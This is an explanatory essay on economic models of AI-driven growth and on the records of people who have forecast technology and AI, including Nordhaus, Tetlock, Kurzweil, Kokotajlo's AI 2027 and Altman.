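Economists who expect slower change start from what automation has done so far. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) modelled production in American industries as a set of tasks and found that capital's productivity in a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. At three points a year, the ratio of machine to human productivity in a task doubles in about 24 years. Automation accounts for around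 half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a discussion with the two economists.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper that forecasts output 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be. Spread over 14 years, this would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would notice. The forecast is modest because the paper treats production as a chain with weak links, in which tasks that machines do poorly hold back the rest. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American output, so in this model an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

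The result in the software example depends heavily on how s is defined. Two per cent is the share people now spend on software, so it reflects the value of having more of the software they already buy. If a program could do an accountant's whole job, the relevant share would include the accountant's salary. Counting all the work people do at computers would give a far larger figure, but it would apply only if programs could do that work reliably.

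Charles Jones does not rule out a large acceleration in growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to slow the process. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets his essay as an argument for small effects in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

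Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. In Jones's fastest scenario, in which every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog post forecasts at least 30% by then. The world economy has never grown at either rate. Even at 13%, output would double in less than six years, leaving institutions far less time to adapt than they have now.

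How many tasks there are at each level of difficulty for machines may matter more than the average pace of improvement. Hanson compared automation to a rising sea, with the tasks machines do best already under water and those people do best on high ground. If the land slopes steadily, each rise floods a few more tasks. But if many tasks sit on a wide plateau because they all require ordinary human intelligence, a small further rise could flood them together. The automated share might then go from a third to nine-tenths within a few years, with no earlier sign of it in the history of automation.

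Jones and Tonetti assume a more gradual process, with tasks becoming automated one group after another. They mention Moravec's paradox, which is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. If this continues, much office work could be automated at about the same time while cleaning, building and nursing still need people. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that general-purpose robots might take much longer than other kinds of automation, and call this one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth.

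### Nordhaus's tests

If an explosion were approaching, economic statistics might show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined an economic singularity as a boundary after which growth increases sharply, as ever-faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He thought the main question was how well information technology can substitute for other things, especially labour.

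Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily machines can replace human labor. If it is above 1, machines that become cheaper and better take a growing share of income. If it is below 1, their share shrinks, because people spend more on the work that machines can't do. *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let technology make capital 10% more effective each year. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed constant.

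The acceleration can take a long time. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and its effective amount per worker grows by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by only 2% a year, so capital needs about 35 years to reach half of all income. Forecasters who watched capital's share would have decades of warning, unless a new kind of machine suddenly raised the elasticity.

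Nordhaus compared six predictions from his model with the data and found that four pointed in the wrong direction. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, explains that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the post interprets as not before 2100.

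Research from 2026 gives little sign that the answer has changed. Jones describes American growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, all in the range where machines earn a smaller share of income as they improve. This evidence is weaker than a full repeat of the six tests would be, because a 150-year average could hide a change in the last year or two.

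Davidson accepts that the tests are a reason to doubt that explosive growth will begin within about twenty years, but thinks they reveal little about later decades. The calculation of steady automation supports him, since growth stays modest until only a few per cent of the work is left to automate. The tests are strong evidence that no economic explosion had begun when Nordhaus wrote, but much weaker evidence about the effects of machines that could replace people in most jobs, because nobody had built any.

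### What interest rates could reveal

Financial markets offer a test that looks ahead. Hanson predicted that interest rates in a robot economy would be about as high as its growth rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In a standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3% after inflation. Expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

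In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used interest rates to test whether investors expected a very good or very bad outcome from AI. Either expectation should raise rates. They pointed out that a high chance of human extinction would do so because nobody benefits from savings they won't live to spend. They argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome in the next 30 years.

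Low interest rates are weaker evidence against outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. If a bond makes a single payment in T years, and there is a probability p of an explosion or extinction before then, the payment is at worst worthless to its owner in those futures and keeps its normal value in the rest. The possibility can therefore lower the bond's price by at most a fraction p, which raises its annual interest rate by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

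| Chance of explosion or extinction before payment | Most it could add to a 10-year rate | Most it could add to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 23 percentage points | 7.7 percentage points |

If investors gave explosive growth a 10% chance within 30 years, the long-term interest rate might rise by less than half a percentage point. Government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide an effect that small. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they are compatible with odds like Davidson's.

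The test also measures only what investors believe, and they may be wrong. Someone who holds the event horizon thesis could accept that rates were low and reply that investors can't foresee the trigger event's effects either. But then interest rates could not be evidence for or against the thesis.

### Large changes in a slow economy

Output can also be the wrong thing to measure. Jones points out that weak links may slow AI's benefits and speed up its risks. A factory needs nearly all its parts working to produce more, but one broken part may stop it. An AI system that was superhuman only at writing software could add little to growth because so much other work remained, but someone could still use it to attack the financial system. Growth might be an ordinary 2% in the year before such an attack, and forecasters who watched only output would have no warning.

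## How far ahead forecasters have seen

Checking past predictions tests foresight more directly than studying growth models or interest rates. If forecasters have a prediction horizon, it should be visible in their records.

The Brier score is one measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

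People with no special knowledge can usually beat 0.25 by using the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. Suppose one country in ten will build a nuclear weapon in the next 25 years.

| Forecaster | Probability for the country that builds one | Probabilities for the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the base rate | 10% | 10% each | 0.090 |
| Well informed | 60% | 5% each | 0.018 |
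| Confident about the wrong country | 5% | 60% for one, 5% for each of the rest | 0.128 |

A forecaster has reached the prediction horizon when their score is no better than the base rate's score, which is 0.09 here. The last row shows that confident opinions can do worse than no opinion. In Hanson's fog, a well-informed forecaster's advantage would shrink gradually as they looked further ahead, whereas at a sharp horizon it would disappear at once.

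### A test over 25 years

Few researchers have scored forecasts that look decades ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden were to declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers had to wait until 2022 to score the last answers.

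Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, since nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: base rate | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
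| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew as forecasters looked further ahead on both nuclear and border questions, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error score was still half the base rate's. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate fell from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25, and experts did no better than other forecasters. The base rate was hard to beat because the researchers calculated it from what happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

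The nuclear experts did no better than the base rate at five years, when so few countries had changed their status that there was little to predict. So a forecaster's advantage can grow with the length of the forecast before it shrinks.

The experts did well because they could tell which countries were likely to get nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts had more knowledge to draw on here, because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands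 what makes borders change.

The evidence is limited. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, so one lucky guess could greatly affect the results. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round low probabilities to 0 or 10%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose favourable questions from a fairly calm period. Still, the evidence counts against the claim that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead.

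### What people foresaw before earlier transformations

Those forecasts were about changes within a familiar world. Earlier technological transformations are closer to what the event horizon thesis describes, but people who lived before them rarely gave probabilities that anyone could score. Historians are also more likely to remember a correct prediction than the many wrong ones.

People living through the industrial revolution foresaw little of it. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work. Smith understood how dividing labour raises output, but he thought a country would eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and location allowed, and that wages and profits would then be low. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would keep growing to the limit of the food supply. Over the next century, the population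 of England and Wales more than tripled while living standards rose. Neither man, though a careful observer of the economy, expected growth to continue as it did.

The telephone was easier to forecast. In March 1878, two years after receiving his patent, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors how cables could link houses, shops and factories through a central office. He expected wires to join the offices of different cities so people could talk across a country. This is a good description of the network that companies later built.

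People were less successful at predicting who would want telephones and why. William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. American telephone companies promoted the telephone for business and practical errands. According to the sociologist Claude Fischer, they were slow to encourage friendly conversation, which became one of the telephone's main uses.

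H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" dropped from aircraft in a novel of 1914, 31 years before Hiroshima. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, knew far more physics, but in 1933 he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Forecasts improved quickly after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a few kilograms of one type of uranium could make a very powerful bomb. They warned that the wind would spread radioactive material and that the best defence might be the threat to retaliate. In June 1945 a committee of scientists led by James Franck estimated that other countries might need three or four years to catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

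The longer-term politics were harder to foresee. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Wells had expected an atomic war to lead to a world government. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase Altman adapted in 2025 to describe intelligence.

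Informed people foresaw what the telephone and the atomic bomb would do much better than how society would use them. But some social effects were predictable too. Frisch, Peierls and Franck's committee foresaw deterrence and an arms race because both followed from two simple facts: there was no good defence, and other countries could build the same weapon. The best forecasts came after someone had discovered the working principle, when people could reason about its consequences. The industrial revolution had no single such principle, which may be one reason people at the time foresaw so little of it.

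### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

In 1993, Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and about four years of the window remain. Because he gave no probability and allowed a 25-year window, his forecast was less risky than a single date would have been.

He also listed symptoms that people should see as the event approached:

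- Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until true technological unemployment arrived. Machines have moved into skilled work such as programming, but mass unemployment has not followed so far.
- Radical ideas would spread faster. Vinge thought that an idea which once took decades to become familiar took only about 18 months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He gave no way to measure this.
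- The idea of a singularity would become commonplace. It has become much more familiar, at least among people who follow technology.

He also said that one sign the singularity was not going to happen might be hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in about 2005, but manufacturers kept improving performance by making chips do more work in parallel.

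Vinge's forecasts were mostly right about the direction of change. But gradual automation could produce the same symptoms without any trigger event, so they are weak evidence that his theory is right.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the worlds of 2009 and 2019, so his predictions can be compared at ten and twenty years ahead. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, a project on the LessWrong forum, nine volunteers graded 172 of his statements about 2009 and judged about half of them right and half wrong. In his own 2010 review, Kurzweil rated 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. The project concluded that he was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

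Kurzweil's predictions for 20 years ahead were much less accurate than those for 10 years ahead. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019. They judged 12% true, another 12% weakly true and more than half strongly wrong, Slashdot reported. They unanimously judged five predictions false, including three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and a fully convincing simulation of touch.

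The two predictions they considered most accurate were that the existence of an underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a major political problem, with databases recording nearly everything people did. Both predicted that an existing social problem would continue, which may be easier than predicting new behaviour.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions may have been wrong only about timing. He predicted that most meetings and lessons would be held online in 2019, and they moved online in 2020, though because of a pandemic rather than a new technology. Grading strictly by date counts a prediction that comes true late as completely wrong, but if dates are ignored, almost any prediction could eventually count as correct.

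### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the most impressive recent record. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast for each year from 2022 to 2026. He based each year's forecast on the one before. He had meant to continue past the arrival of human-level AI but "chickened out", as he wrote when he introduced *AI 2027*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project.

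In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 of the predictions. The table corrects an addition error in the original totals.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share of predictions that were fully right falls each year, but the grader spent only about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. Judges can also disagree. The grader called the prediction that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024 one of the most impressive, but Clara Collier counted it as a miss in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026).

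For the last two years of his forecast, Kokotajlo also correctly predicted that AI agents would be able to use a computer and browse the internet in 2025, and that AI assistants would become important in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and told Collier that the number was already in the billions. He wrongly expected companies to create agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. They used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

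Kokotajlo said he had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He got other dates wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and that an AI system did well at Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all of them fell behind schedule.

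Kokotajlo's largest error was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into separate systems for different political groups. He now believes he was probably wrong, but he isn't sure how much covert influence exists, since the people running it don't publish their results. Forecasts about society like this one can therefore be harder to score, as well as harder to make, than forecasts of a model's test results, which anyone can look up.

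The grader of the first three years also found that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than his social ones, and thought he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, continues past the point where Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast ended. In its story, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in 2027, and superhuman intelligence follows within the year.

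In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters compared the first months of the story with what had happened. They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the pace in the story. For example:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
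| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

A slower pace delays later events by more than earlier ones. The story set some events in January 2027, about 21 months after it appeared. At 65% of the pace, they would happen after 21/0.65, or about 32 months, in December 2027. Events set in December 2027 would move to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project expected the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

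The same group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the group had removed some older predictions from the comparison and changed how it scored another. The forecasters were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. The story had also predicted that Chinese leaders would bring their country's AI projects together under central control in mid-2026, but they hadn't.

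The forecasters graded their own predictions, so these grades call for some caution. But they published figures that outsiders could check, and they reported large errors. Their success so far is limited evidence about their later predictions, because a forecaster can be right about a company's revenue in 2025 and wrong about whether AI will improve itself rapidly two years later.

*AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less well grounded after 2026, partly because later years are further away, but also because the story's AI systems begin to have compounding effects on the world in 2027. Kokotajlo similarly told Collier that *AI 2027* would probably be harder to get right than his 2021 essay because it covers more technological transitions, including new AI designs and an intelligence explosion, even though it covers fewer years. In his view, how far ahead someone can see depends more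 on how much changes than on how many years pass.

During 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland brought them about a year and a half closer, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, after seeing AI complete longer tasks and being impressed by new programming agents. The dates also depend on judgement. The group says it based some of the settings in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) on data and the rest on intuitive guesses.

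### Altman's predictions

Altman declared humanity past the event horizon in a June 2025 essay that also included predictions for the next two years. He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year. He predicted that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

Altman's prediction for 2026 looks correct. In early 2026, for instance, AI systems helped solve several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Altman did not say what would count as a novel insight, and a system called AlphaEvolve had already found a new way to multiply certain small matrices in May 2025, a month before he wrote. His prediction for 2027 has a similar problem, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. Both predictions were vague and looked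 only one or two years ahead, so they are weak evidence of how far Altman could see.

### Expert panels and changing dates

Groups of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how well the best AI system would score a year later on a test of competition mathematics. Their median forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. They were also too low on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%.

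*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament, held in 2022, that brought together subject specialists and superforecasters. Both groups forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two groups also disagreed about long-term dangers from AI, and four months of discussion did not change either side's views much. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that such distant forecasts resemble opinion polls, since they record what people believe and nobody can check them for decades.

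More recent forecasts have not all been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey from the start of 2025 in which people predicted AI's performance on benchmarks and its effects on the world. The AI Futures Project reports that they expected a score of 88% on the SWE-bench programming test by the end of the year, whereas the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

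Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed far more. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was in the 2050s in early 2022. By the middle of 2023 it had moved to the early 2030s, and it has stayed near there since. A shift of about twenty years in eighteen months suggests the earlier date was unreliable. The later stability is only weak evidence of accuracy, since forecasters may agree and still be wrong.

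Expertise may not help much in predicting when AI will arrive. A 2012 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no clear difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. But AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* points out that some people, including I. J. Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. AI Impacts also thought others were in the wrong group, so the comparison can't show whether experts do better.

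### Whether forecasters see less far than before

About half of Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead came true, while Kokotajlo's share had fallen to half by his second year. The usable range may have shortened less than these figures suggest, because Kokotajlo made detailed claims about training costs, revenue and political reactions, while many of Kurzweil's statements were broader and therefore easier to get right.

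The panels' results don't show a steady decline either. In 2021, forecasters made a huge error about mathematics when looking only one year ahead, but they made a smaller one about programming in 2025. They may have learned to expect faster progress, or the second test may have been easier to predict. To tell whether the range has changed, researchers would need comparable questions asked every year and scored at the same distances ahead, which none of these records provides.

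How far ahead forecasters can see may also depend on the subject. World population, for example, changes slowly. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, quotes a 1980 forecast that the population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high. Nobody has shown comparable accuracy about AI's abilities twenty years ahead. Faster progress in AI could therefore make computing harder to predict without doing the same for population or geography.

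Once people know how a technology works, they can often foresee its capabilities by extending trends or working out the next engineering step. Its social effects also depend on what people want and on how companies and governments respond. Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda and the telephone companies' mistake about conversation were both about social effects. Still, capabilities are not always easier to foresee. Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, and panels of forecasters failed to predict large improvements in AI's mathematical ability.

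### Why the records stop before the trigger

All of these records cover a world without superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense. The event horizon thesis is compatible with good forecasts up to the trigger event, so Kokotajlo's success up to 2026 isn't evidence against it. His errors aren't evidence for it either, because people also make mistakes about ordinary technology.

If forecasts gradually got worse as the event approached, that would support the view that speed is the problem. With a sharp horizon, there might be no sign beforehand, and one-month forecasts would stay as accurate as ever until the month of the event.

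A good record can also depend on a rare event not having happened yet. Tetlock and colleagues asked their 1997 group how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10 years and within 25. Nuclear experts gave average estimates of 5% and 11%, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used nuclear weapons in either period, so the experts scored better. If someone had used them in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the two questions compared with 0.73 for the others. People who have learned to expect continuity may likewise go from looking like the best forecasters to looking like the worst when an abrupt change happens.

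A real test would need precise forecasts, recorded before the trigger event, about the world after it. It would also need agreement on what counts as the event. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptic had to make that description checkable. The AI Futures Project doubts that people will be able to say with much confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether the transition in its story will begin in 2027.
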